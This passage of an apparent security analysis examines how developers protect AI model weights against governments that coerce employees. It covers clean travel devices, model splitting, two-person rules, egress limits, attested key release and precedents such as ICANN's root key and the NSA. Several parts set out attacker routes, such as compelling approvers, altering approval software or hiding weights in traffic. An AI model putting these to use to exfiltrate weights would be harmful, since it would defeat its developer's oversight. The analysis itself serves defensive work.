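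These protections don't help when officers have the engineer in a side room with her token and her PIN, because they can use the real website. The address is correct, the attestation is genuine, and the signature proves only that someone with the PIN touched the token. The token still prevents them from copying her private key, so to keep their access they must keep the token or the session they opened. Her employer can revoke both once it knows.

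### Token at home, suspended account, remote revocation

Leaving the token at home solves the problem only if the engineer has no other way to log in, and she often does. Many people register a spare token or a phone. Some phones also copy their login keys, or passkeys, to the owner's other devices through a cloud account, so the engineer might be able to restore a passkey on a new phone while the officers watch. Companies also need a procedure for employees who lose their tokens. If the help desk will register a new token after a video call, the officers can have her make that call.

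Suspending the engineer's account while she travels deals with all of these, provided that the suspension also closes open sessions, disables the access keys that her scripts use and takes her off the list of approvers. She must not be able to lift the suspension just by asking. Her employer could require her to come back to the office, where a colleague who knows her reactivates the account. But she can't do much work while she is away, or approve anyone else's. If two of five approvers are traveling and the quorum is three, the other three must all approve.

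With remote revocation, the engineer keeps her access while she travels, and someone at home disables it after learning that she is in trouble. This may be too late, because a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in about two hours and 13 minutes, and data centers have much faster ones. If she has agreed to call a colleague every evening, the weights could be copied before anyone notices a missed call. Revocation is still a useful backup, because if officers keep her token, it stops them from using it the following week.

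For an engineer with access to weights, suspension is the best of these measures because it takes effect before she leaves and covers login methods she has forgotten.

### A clean travel device from issue to return

To prepare clean travel devices for an engineer, security staff wipe a spare laptop and phone before the trip, install fresh software and record what they installed. They add her slides, itinerary and contacts, and set up a temporary mail account that holds only messages about the trip. They leave out her password manager, her chat history and the software that connects to the company's internal network. Her usual laptop and token stay at the office, and her personal phone should too if she has ever used it to log in at work or to chat with colleagues about the model.

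At the border, the engineer can unlock everything the officers ask her to. If they take a device out of her sight, or she leaves it in a hotel room, she should assume that someone has copied or altered it. If she needs another document during the trip, a colleague at home decides whether to send it, assuming the officers will read it too.

When she returns, she hands in the devices without connecting them to the company's network. Security staff close the temporary account and change any other password that she typed while she was away. They can compare the software with their record, but the check might miss well-hidden malware, so destroying the devices is safer. Tyagi and colleagues similarly conclude that if officers have planted malware that outlasts the search, a BurnBox user's only remedy is never to open the sensitive files on that device again.

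According to Tyagi and colleagues, wiping a device before crossing a border is already common. They object that the traveler loses her contacts, travel documents and most of what makes the device useful. A loan device with a few selected files avoids most of these losses.

The US Department of Homeland Security's January 2018 guidelines, as Atwater and Goldberg describe them, let officers search a device without a warrant, but only for data that can be read without a network connection. Under this rule, an empty laptop gives officers little to look at. But other states may not limit searches this way, and a state that wants a model has a strong reason not to. If the empty laptop can still log in to the company's servers, officers can use it to reach whatever the engineer can reach.

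A developer can check whether a clean travel device protects the weights by imagining that the engineer lands without luggage and buys a new laptop at the airport. If she could reach the weights using what she remembers and what the help desk would send her, the clean device protects only her old files. It also doesn't protect what she knows, and RAND proposes travel restrictions for people who hold algorithmic insights.

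### Dividing the model itself

A state can still target the model running on the servers at home, however well the traveler is prepared. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) investigated whether several parties could each hold part of a model and run it together, so that nobody has all of it.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. In the simplest split, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others, so neither can use the model alone. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who runs it through his. Splitting the model this way adds little computation. The cryptographic alternatives available in 2018 required at least 24 times as much computation for each multiplication, and homomorphic encryption required more than 1,000 times as much.

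However, splitting a model is much less secure than splitting a key, because most of a model reveals a great deal about the rest, while too few key shares reveal nothing about the key. To find out how much, Martic and colleagues trained several models, replaced one layer of each with random numbers and trained it again, which they call model completion. The test assumes that the attacker has all the other layers and the full training data or, for models that learned to play games, the simulated environment.

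The table gives the cost of retraining as a share of the original cost of reaching the same level. Each range covers the different layers removed, using the better of the two main retraining methods. The last column is for an attacker who settles for 80 percent of the improvement from the original training.

| Model | Task | Full performance | 80 percent of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognizing images | 39–44% | 8–22% |
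| ResNet50 | Recognizing images | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | Playing Atari games | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow | Playing Atari games | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, if the attacker also has its stored experience | Playing Atari games | 39–52% | 26–35% |

An attacker who accepts a somewhat worse image model can therefore get one with very little training. The size of the missing layer had little effect on how much training it took to replace. A3C's first layer has only 8,192 of the model's roughly 1.27 million weights, yet it took the most training to replace, so a developer can't tell how safe a split is by counting the weights in each part.

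Martic and colleagues regard their figures as upper limits, because they tried only a few methods and think that much faster ones probably exist. The models are also tiny by today's standards. If the typical figure of 40 percent applied to GPT-4, which RAND says cost $78 million to train, a state with all but one layer would need about $31 million and the training data. That might stop a criminal gang, but a government could easily afford it. A state that held only one of five equal parts would presumably have to spend much more, but the experiments didn't test this.

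A state could also collect the parts one at a time by compelling different people over several months. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against this that resembles refreshing key shares. The researchers work at the company Pluralis Research and want strangers to be able to train a model together without any of them taking the full model.

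In a toy example of the method, one machine multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, for a total factor of 30. The first machine picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies its factor by it, while the second divides its factor by the same number. Their factors become 12 and 2.5, and the total is still 30. Someone who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would get 15 instead. The real system does this with large random matrices, and the machines discard each matrix after using it.

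Long and colleagues tried this on two small language models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before, provided the calculations were precise enough. For the larger model, the researchers estimate that a change every 30 seconds adds about 3 percent to the running time and 10 percent to the memory. They then simulated an attack by combining layers of this model from different moments. The combined model initially performed about as badly as an untrained one, and training it to a fixed standard took at least 60 percent of the computation needed from scratch. This result can't be compared directly with the one for plain splitting, because in this test the attacker has every layer, but the layers don't fit together.

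An attacker who sees the same input pass through the model at both moments may also be able to calculate how to fit the parts together and so obtain the model with almost no effort. Long and colleagues think this is impractical and easy to prevent. But they ran their experiments on a single machine, and they assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines.

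That assumption doesn't suit a company, though it may suit a network of strangers. An administrator who can read all the machines at the same moment gets parts that fit together, and one who can change the program can make it save the matrices. Splitting a model therefore protects against compulsion only if different people in different countries run the parts and none of them can change the others' software. The model's output would then have to cross borders for every token. Long and colleagues cite a speed of up to 6 tokens per second for earlier systems that spread a 70-billion-weight model over many participants' machines. That might be enough for a few researchers but not for a popular service. They also warn that nobody could inspect the complete weights, which would hinder safety evaluations.

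## What AI developers and security standards require for access to weights

Splitting a popular model across countries would make it too slow, so a developer keeps complete copies on many servers and must control which employees can reach them. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published several versions of its rules for this since 2023. The rules include a two-person requirement that could hinder officers who detain one engineer to get the weights. But since May 2025, Anthropic's formal security commitments have excluded the case of an engineer coerced in this way.

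### From a proposal to a working rule

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed "two-party control" for all systems used to develop, train, host and run advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to the most important systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get in for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only when two people bring two keys, and argued that even a young AI company without a large budget could do it. It suggested that governments require such controls from the AI and cloud companies they buy from.

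In October 2024 Anthropic published more detailed plans, which it called non-binding. To get temporary access to weights, an employee would need to use a hardware login device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.

The rule was in operation by May 2025, according to Anthropic's report on activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Any employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorization at that time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic claims only that the rule makes someone who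 compromises one user account less likely to reach the weights.

The report doesn't specify where the second person must be or whether the requester can choose them. Neither detail matters against a thief who has stolen one password. But if both people work in the same building, their home government can compel both at once. If the requester can choose, officers can make her pick the colleague least likely to question the request.

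### Which insiders the commitments leave out

The ASL-3 security standard commits Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by compromising an insider.

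Anthropic also excludes some of its own staff, and it widened that exclusion on May 14, 2025. According to its version history, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Since then it has excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access, not skill. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider can't get into those systems, even temporarily. The engineer in the side room is a sophisticated insider if she is allowed to request access, and she becomes a state-compromised one when the officers make her request it. Either classification would be enough to exclude her.

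The two-person rule governs people who can request access, but Anthropic's commitment excludes them. The rule may still work against them, but Anthropic hasn't committed to making it strong enough. Its report does list coercing employees among the physical attacks it considered. If a criminal gang threatens an engineer who has access, the gang is in scope as an attacker but the engineer is out of scope as an insider, and it isn't clear whether the commitment covers the case.

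Anthropic excludes targeted state attacks because it expects further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for chemical weapons, since a capable state already has chemists. But a state may want a model for many other purposes, which this argument doesn't cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. Once AI can replace a company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic says, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest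 access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also says the controls should bind everyone, including the CEO.

Controls that stop a malicious CEO could also stop one who is carrying out a government's order, so this recommendation is also relevant to orders directed at the company, although Anthropic's stated concern is misuse of the models. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because stopping while competitors continued might make the world less safe. It also recommends calibrating security to the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If a developer's own government were part of such a regime, the developer might not count it among those attackers, even though that government can most easily compel the developer's staff.

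### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's two-person rule doesn't govern the people who run the data centers that host its models. In November 2025 this led to a public argument over *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). Habryka inferred from the regions where customers can use Claude that its weights sit in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. He argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could send a team to extract the weights, with almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to resisting corporate espionage teams, so he thought it was probably breaking that policy.

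Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in all Anthropic cloud environments without exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the scenario was out of scope and that "insider" naturally includes anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. Habryka thought that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read the word that way. He estimated that this reading would put the number of sophisticated insiders at 2,000 to 3,000, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights.

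Karnofsky then narrowed his reading, saying he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves and didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. On this reading, a data center technician who can touch a machine but has no permission to see the weights is in scope again. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

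Another participant pointed out that Amazon builds its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can reach a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking it. The NCC Group review is better evidence than either side's assurances, but it concerns one provider's design and doesn't show what would happen if a government took over the building.

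Habryka put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider stealing the weights worth attempting within a year at about 6 percent, partly because it would be a huge scandal. A cloud company that opens its server racks under a court order doesn't run the same risk to its reputation. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including approvals for deploying models, but the partner's own staff give those approvals, and they may all live in the country that issued the order.

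### RAND's five levels

Anthropic's industry recommendations refer to security levels that RAND defined in its 2024 study of model weights. Each level should be enough to stop a particular class of attacker:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
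| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, which means being able to resist routine state operations, for developers whose models could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. For its own models at that threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more potential uses. It has therefore committed itself only to a standard that excludes targeted state operations.

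The most detailed standard so far, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026), covers the middle level and proposes 262 controls against 31 attack methods that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible. They expect that developers can introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. The report presents peer-reviewed expert judgment about what should work and does not document developers' experience with the controls.

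RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalog of security measures. The catalog's dual authorization controls require two people to approve changes to a system, the moving or deletion of audit records, and chosen high-privilege commands. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation also makes it harder for officers to know whom to compel next, unless an engineer they have already compelled can look up the schedule.

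SL3 is meant to defend against criminals and insiders, and criminals, like states, coerce people. A developer that follows SL3 should therefore plan for threats against an honest engineer, even if it leaves defense against states to the higher levels.

RAND's ranking of attackers by capability fits legal compulsion poorly, because detaining a visitor takes no technical skill. A government whose hackers would struggle against SL2 can still stop an engineer at its airport. A developer can't tell from the five levels which governments can reach its staff, so it has to count separately the holders each government can reach.

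OpenAI described similar access rules in June 2024. More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds its research model weights, and its research network allows outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels, from roughly SL2 for many of the dangerous capabilities it lists to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are also the companies' own statements. OpenAI's approval rule is more useful against compulsion because it requires a second person, whereas a target level doesn't specify how many people must agree.

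### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer needs a model's full weights on a test server to track down a fault. Anthropic has described all the main parts of the process below, but the times and details are invented for illustration.

1. The engineer logs in on a company laptop with her security key. She asks to read one model on one server for four hours and explains the fault.
2. The system sends her request to a colleague, who logs in with his own key, reads her explanation and approves.
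3. The system gives her a credential that works only for that model and server. It expires after four hours.
4. A central log records the request, the approval and each file she opens. Software searches the log for unusual behavior and alerts the security staff.
5. If she tries to send the weights outside the protected network, a limit on outgoing traffic slows the transfer and another alert goes off.

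Officers could attack this process through any of four people:

| Person they compel | What that person can do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Invent a believable reason and let the officers use the access | Approval that doesn't allow copying to another place |
| Approver | Approve a bad request, or ask a junior colleague to file one | Approvers chosen at random in other countries |
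| Administrator | Change the approver list, the approval software, the log or the traffic limit | A second reviewer and a waiting period for such changes |
| Emergency-access holder | Skip the approval | Emergency access that can't export weights |

The requester may not have to lie to get approval. If she has a genuine fault to fix, her colleague will approve her request for good reasons, and the officers can take over once the access begins. If he is suspicious and calls her, she will answer from the side room and tell him that everything is fine. He would learn more from her travel calendar, which the system could check automatically, refusing all requests from people who are abroad.

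The scope of the colleague's approval also matters. If he approves the engineer, she can do anything her access permits for four hours. But if he approves only one operation, such as loading the model on a named server, she has to make another request to copy it elsewhere and give a reason that is harder to invent. Hardly any legitimate task requires sending a complete model to an outside address, so a developer could require three or four approvals for that without slowing down anyone's work.

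The administrator is a bigger problem because he can remove the approval rule instead of satisfying it. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects weights, assigns critical parts of that code to particular teams and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically. A signature, like a login, can't show whether the signer is under threat. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes that a person has already approved. This saves time, but a compelled administrator could get a harmless change approved and then add the harmful part in an update. Anthropic says it uses Claude mainly for less sensitive files. For the approval software, it would be safer for a person to review every update.

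Almost every company has some emergency access, since the approval system can fail. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do, but did not say how many there were or who could use them. Few emergencies require anyone to export the weights, so a company can let one person restart a failed service and still require a quorum for export. Officers who forced an engineer to declare a false emergency would then gain very little.

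### Slowing the file down

Because model weights are large, limiting outgoing traffic can slow their theft. Anthropic calls its version of this control more unusual and experimental than its others, and in May 2025 described it as preliminary. It hopes eventually to set the limit so low that even an attacker who has broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal a model undetected.

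The effect is easy to calculate. The table uses a model of one terabyte that stores each weight in 16 bits, and the same model rounded to four bits, which takes up a quarter of the space:

| Outgoing limit | Full model | Rounded model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
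| 0.1 megabytes per second | 116 days | 29 days |

At the lowest transfer limits, officers can't get the model in one session. They have to keep the engineer cooperating and her employer unsuspecting for days or weeks, while she misses meetings and her access expires every few hours. An alert or a missed evening call is then useful, because most of the file has not yet been transferred when somebody notices.

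The limit on outgoing data can't be zero, because customers need answers. A service that sends out a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends four megabytes per second. If someone could replace all the answers with weights, the full model would be out in less than three days, but customers would notice at once. Hiding the weights in one percent of the traffic would take about 289 days. The developer therefore has to check what is leaving as well as how much, and the people who maintain those checks could also be targets for compulsion.

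A traffic limit doesn't protect small amounts of data. Even at 0.1 megabytes per second, a 32-byte encryption key can be sent out in less than a thousandth of a second, and a written description of a training method takes hardly longer. The limit also doesn't help if someone carries a drive out of the data center or a host government seizes the servers.

Air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, go further. They would be particularly effective in the airport scenario, since nothing the engineer did from abroad could reach the weights. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running its usual work in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though it had postponed the matching physical security. It planned to move some of the systems that run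 finished models into isolated environments soon. It also aimed to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, much of it confidential, by July 2027.

### Keys that only approved machines receive

Instead of asking a person to approve each decryption, a developer can set conditions in advance and have a program release the key to any machine that meets them. The cloud security company OPAQUE published a specification for this in September 2026, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It's meant for developers that place their models on customers' servers. As Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it, the weights arrive encrypted, and the server has to earn the key:

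1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The server's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires this, produces an attestation. It ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a temporary key for the delivery.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and makes sure that the evidence is recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates.
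4. If everything matches the conditions that the developer signed, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this running program can open it. If not, the server gets no key.

No employee needs to see the key, so an engineer who administers the server can't hand it over. The developer can also withdraw permission, which prevents future releases of the key.

The evidence that this works is still thin. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public test suite has 91 checks, but it uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. Help Net Security points out that passing the tests shows the logic is correct, but the developer must test the actual machine separately.

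Physical attacks are a harder limit. A chip signs its attestation with a secret key, and the broker can't tell whether a valid signature came from the chip or from someone who has extracted the key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE cites their work without claiming to have solved the problem. Some of its intended customers want to run models in sovereign clouds, inside their own country's borders. Their government could seize a server and spend months in a laboratory trying to extract its key. With that key, it could imitate an approved machine until someone revoked the certificate. If the chip maker is in its territory, the government might also compel the company to certify a false chip.

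### Who can change the conditions

Officers who can't satisfy the conditions will look for someone who can change them, and in OPAQUE's design the developer signs the conditions. If one engineer holds the signing key, officers can compel her to approve a new program that looks like the old one but copies the weights to a disk. The program will pass the broker's checks, and the broker will release the decryption key. With attested hardware, control over access to the weights moves from the server's administrator to whoever signs the conditions.

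This signing authority is a good candidate for a quorum. Threshold signatures would let any three of five people in different countries approve new conditions. The conditions change when the software does, perhaps every week or two, so there is time to ask three people. A waiting period would let other staff object, and a public log of every change would prevent secret ones. But urgent security fixes would have to wait too, and the developer would be tempted to exempt them.

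The signers also need to know what they are signing. A program measurement is a short string of characters, and a signer cannot tell by looking at it whether the program contains a malicious line. Each signer should therefore read the source code, build the program independently, and compare the result. If all five signers trust one build server, officers need to compel only the person who runs it.

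The list of signers needs the same protection. If one administrator can replace three signers, that person can effectively authorize access alone. The same is true if one person can change the broker's software or the address it uses to look up the conditions. A developer can check for this by listing what each employee could change alone, then what each change would let them change next. The design resists the compulsion of one person only if none of these chains gives access to the weights.

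### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic is the only source for most of what it says about its controls. Its 2025 report cites certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2, for which auditors examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic also says that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It runs simulated attacks but published no results from them, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them simulated an engineer who is compelled to hand over her token and PIN and follow every instruction.

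The 2026 policy adds some outside scrutiny. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not how well they worked. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months. It commits to an outside review of a report if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Those reviewers receive an almost complete version, which could include details of the weight controls that are left out of the public one.

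An incident at Anthropic shows one way access controls can fail, although it didn't involve weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and says that nobody took weights.

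These contractors acted by choice, but officers could have demanded the same key from one of them. With that key, the officers could have used the model without a second approver receiving a request for the weights. Anthropic could have ended that access once it found out, which it couldn't have done with a copy of the weights.

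## Records and failures of multi-person control outside AI

The approval rules at Anthropic and OpenAI are only a few years old, and outsiders know little about how well they work. Other organizations have had multi-person rules for longer, and some have published accounts of how those rules worked, mostly after something went wrong. The fullest record concerns a cryptographic key that helps protect the internet.

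### Who holds the internet's root key

When someone types a web address, their computer looks it up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. DNSSEC is a system of digital signatures that lets the computer check that an entry isn't forged. Each level of the directory authenticates the level below it, and the DNSSEC root key authenticates the top. Anyone with a copy of that key could sign a forged directory that would pass the checks.

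ICANN, a nonprofit in California, manages the key through an affiliate that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each facility has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community. A device will sign only if three of them take part. Seven other people hold shares of a second key, which encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires all of them to be independent of ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. The seven recovery holders must prove once a year they still have their shares.

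IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current holders by name and country:

| Group | Quorum | Countries listed |
|---|---|---|
| Culpeper officers | 3 of 7 | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, US, Zimbabwe |
| El Segundo officers | 3 of 7 | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania |
| Recovery holders | 5 of 7 | China, Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, US (two people) |

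The country code beside a person's name may not show where that person lives. If everyone lived in the listed country, no state could compel more than one officer per facility or more than two recovery holders. But ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) reports that three of the seven Culpeper officers were based in the US in April 2020, enough for a quorum. Only two of the people who held those posts at the time have the US code on IANA's list. A developer that wants to count the holders a state could reach therefore needs to know where they live as well as which passports they have.

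Crypto officers carry little that would be useful to a foreign government. According to slides from RIPE NCC (2020), which serves network operators in Europe and nearby regions, each officer's smart card stays in a deposit box inside a safe at the facility, and the officer takes home only the mechanical key to that box. The officer doesn't hold a secret PIN either, because IANA's policy sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card. If police in another country detained an officer, they would get only the box key. To use it, they would have to enter a secure room in the US that two designated people must open together, and then get into the safes.

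This protects the key well against every government except that of the US. IANA's policy requires each facility to store everything needed to activate the key, so federal agents who took over a facility would have the device and the cards, and could drill open the boxes. ICANN has already drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be a US corporation and to keep its primary operations and systems in the US. Hawker, in a message to a RIPE mailing list titled *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (2025), asked network operators to support moving one facility to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, and complained that the contract forbids the move.

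*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) says the system is meant to prevent collusion and, above all, to stop anyone from getting in undetected. ICANN didn't design it to resist its own government. Davies, who runs IANA, points out that IANA can replace the key if it discovers unauthorized access. An AI developer can't remedy a leak of model weights this way.

### A jammed safe and a travel ban

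About four times a year, officers fly to one of the facilities for a signing ceremony. They follow a published script while outside witnesses watch and a camera streams every step, and anyone present can object. A normal ceremony produces signatures that cover three months. Two ceremonies in early 2020 nearly failed, for reasons unrelated to any attack.

On February 11, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were replacing the locks on the safes when one of the old locks jammed. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days to open the safe. The officers had planned to stay two days at most, and the ceremony needed at least three of them. One officer recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three could stay, and they held the ceremony on the evening of February 15. If one of the three had needed to catch a flight, everyone would have had to meet again later or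 add the work to the next ceremony.

Then the pandemic stopped travel. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on April 23, and without it computers that check signatures would have begun rejecting the directory in July. On April 16 ICANN's board approved four options, in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three officers present.
2. Hold it with the three officers based in the US, on a date that suited all three.
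3. Hold it in El Segundo with staff from the Los Angeles area and without the required officers in the room.
4. Stop signing the root directory and ask operators all over the world to turn off the checks.

ICANN chose the third. Four of the seven officers independently sent their credentials to ICANN staff in Los Angeles, each to a different person, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Seven people, all from ICANN or its affiliate, entered the facility while the officers watched on a private video call and could interrupt. João Damas, one of the El Segundo officers, had expected staff, perhaps with a locksmith, to break into the deposit boxes. This time the staff signed nine months of material so that nobody would have to travel again that year.

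ICANN handled the emergency openly, with auditors and a public stream, but for a short time four of its employees in one city had enough credentials for a quorum. A company-level order to ICANN would have reached all four. By contrast, the officers now listed for El Segundo come from seven countries. Davies says that spreading roles around the world is "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency. He also concedes that ICANN had built the facilities to work without a quorum but hadn't properly defined when it could do so. It changed the procedures on April 6, 17 days before the ceremony.

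A state that can only block the use of a key might push a developer into the same shortcut. If the developer responds by asking the remaining holders to send their shares to headquarters, a quorum ends up in one place. An unfriendly government could cause this deliberately by refusing visas or detaining two or three people. So the developer should decide before any emergency who may receive a share, and rule out any transfer that gives one country a quorum.

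ICANN's decision to sign nine months of material is a better model, because it meant the holders had to meet less often. However, ICANN then had to guard two quarters' worth of unused signatures.

### The NSA's rule after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had privileged access to the networks of the US National Security Agency (NSA), took secret files out on thumb drives. According to Motherboard, the agency had no reliable list of the people with such access, or of those it allowed to copy data to removable media. The agency drew up 40 "Secure-the-Net" measures, including a two-person rule for access to data centers and machine rooms.

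Congress had the Defense Department's inspector general check the NSA's progress. The government released the resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), in redacted form the following year. The auditors examined seven of the 40 measures. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had carried out four of the seven fully or in part, including the two-person rule.

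According to TechTarget's summary of the audit, the NSA had no guidance on managing keys and didn't consistently secure its server racks and other sensitive equipment. Even if two people must enter a machine room together, one can plug a drive into an unlocked rack while the other isn't looking. Government Executive (2017) adds that the agency had no strategy or detailed plan for carrying out the measures. Federal Times quotes the auditors' conclusion that the initiative "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats."

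The auditors chose the seven measures they considered most important for reducing risk, so the results may not be typical of all 40. The report is also ten years old. But it is stronger evidence than a developer's description of its own controls, because outsiders with legal authority inspected the agency. Three years after a huge leak, the NSA still had gaps in how it applied a simple rule, even though it had a large budget, plenty of security experts and the embarrassment of the leak to motivate it.

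A developer that announces a two-person rule could easily be in the same position. It can find out by asking an employee with ordinary access to try to get the weights without help, and by counting every copy, rack and backup the rule is supposed to cover.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

While the NSA's implementation was incomplete, Microsoft followed a two-person arrangement for about a decade, but the second people it chose often couldn't do the job. A 2025 ProPublica investigation revealed that engineers in China were helping to maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Since the department allows only US citizens with security clearances to handle its most sensitive data, Microsoft assigned such citizens, called digital escorts, to supervise the engineers and stop espionage and sabotage.

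ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the skill to police the engineers, who knew far more about the systems. Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. Their clearances were evidence that they wouldn't knowingly help an attacker. But an escort who doesn't understand a command will let a harmful one through if the engineer gives it an innocent explanation.

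This case closely resembles that of a compelled engineer. Experts told ProPublica that a person or company in China can hardly refuse a direct request from the security forces. If those forces had ordered an engineer to insert something harmful, they could not have reached the escort, who was on American soil. China could compel only one of the two people, so the arrangement was sound by that measure. It was still weak, because only the engineer understood the work.

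ProPublica documented a vulnerability but no theft, and its interviews don't show how many harmful commands the escorts would have missed. A company could measure this by mixing harmless imitations of bad commands into the routine ones and counting how many the escorts stop.

Oversight of the arrangement was also poor. According to ProPublica, Pentagon officials did not notice it through three administrations. Microsoft insisted that it had disclosed the practice to the government, but a copy of its security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft has since stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department. In September 2025 the department banned its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and, ProPublica reports, told them to record maintenance by other foreign engineers. An expert can use such records to review the work afterwards,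 perhaps in time to undo sabotage but too late to recover a stolen file.

The people best able to judge a change to the code that guards an AI developer's weights are probably the few engineers who wrote that code, and they are likely to work in the same office as the engineer requesting the change. An approver on another continent is harder for that engineer's government to compel, but may have to take the engineer's word for what the change does. To get approvers who are both independent and competent, a developer has to train people abroad to understand the code and give them enough time to read each request.

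### Ronin: one organization with five signatures

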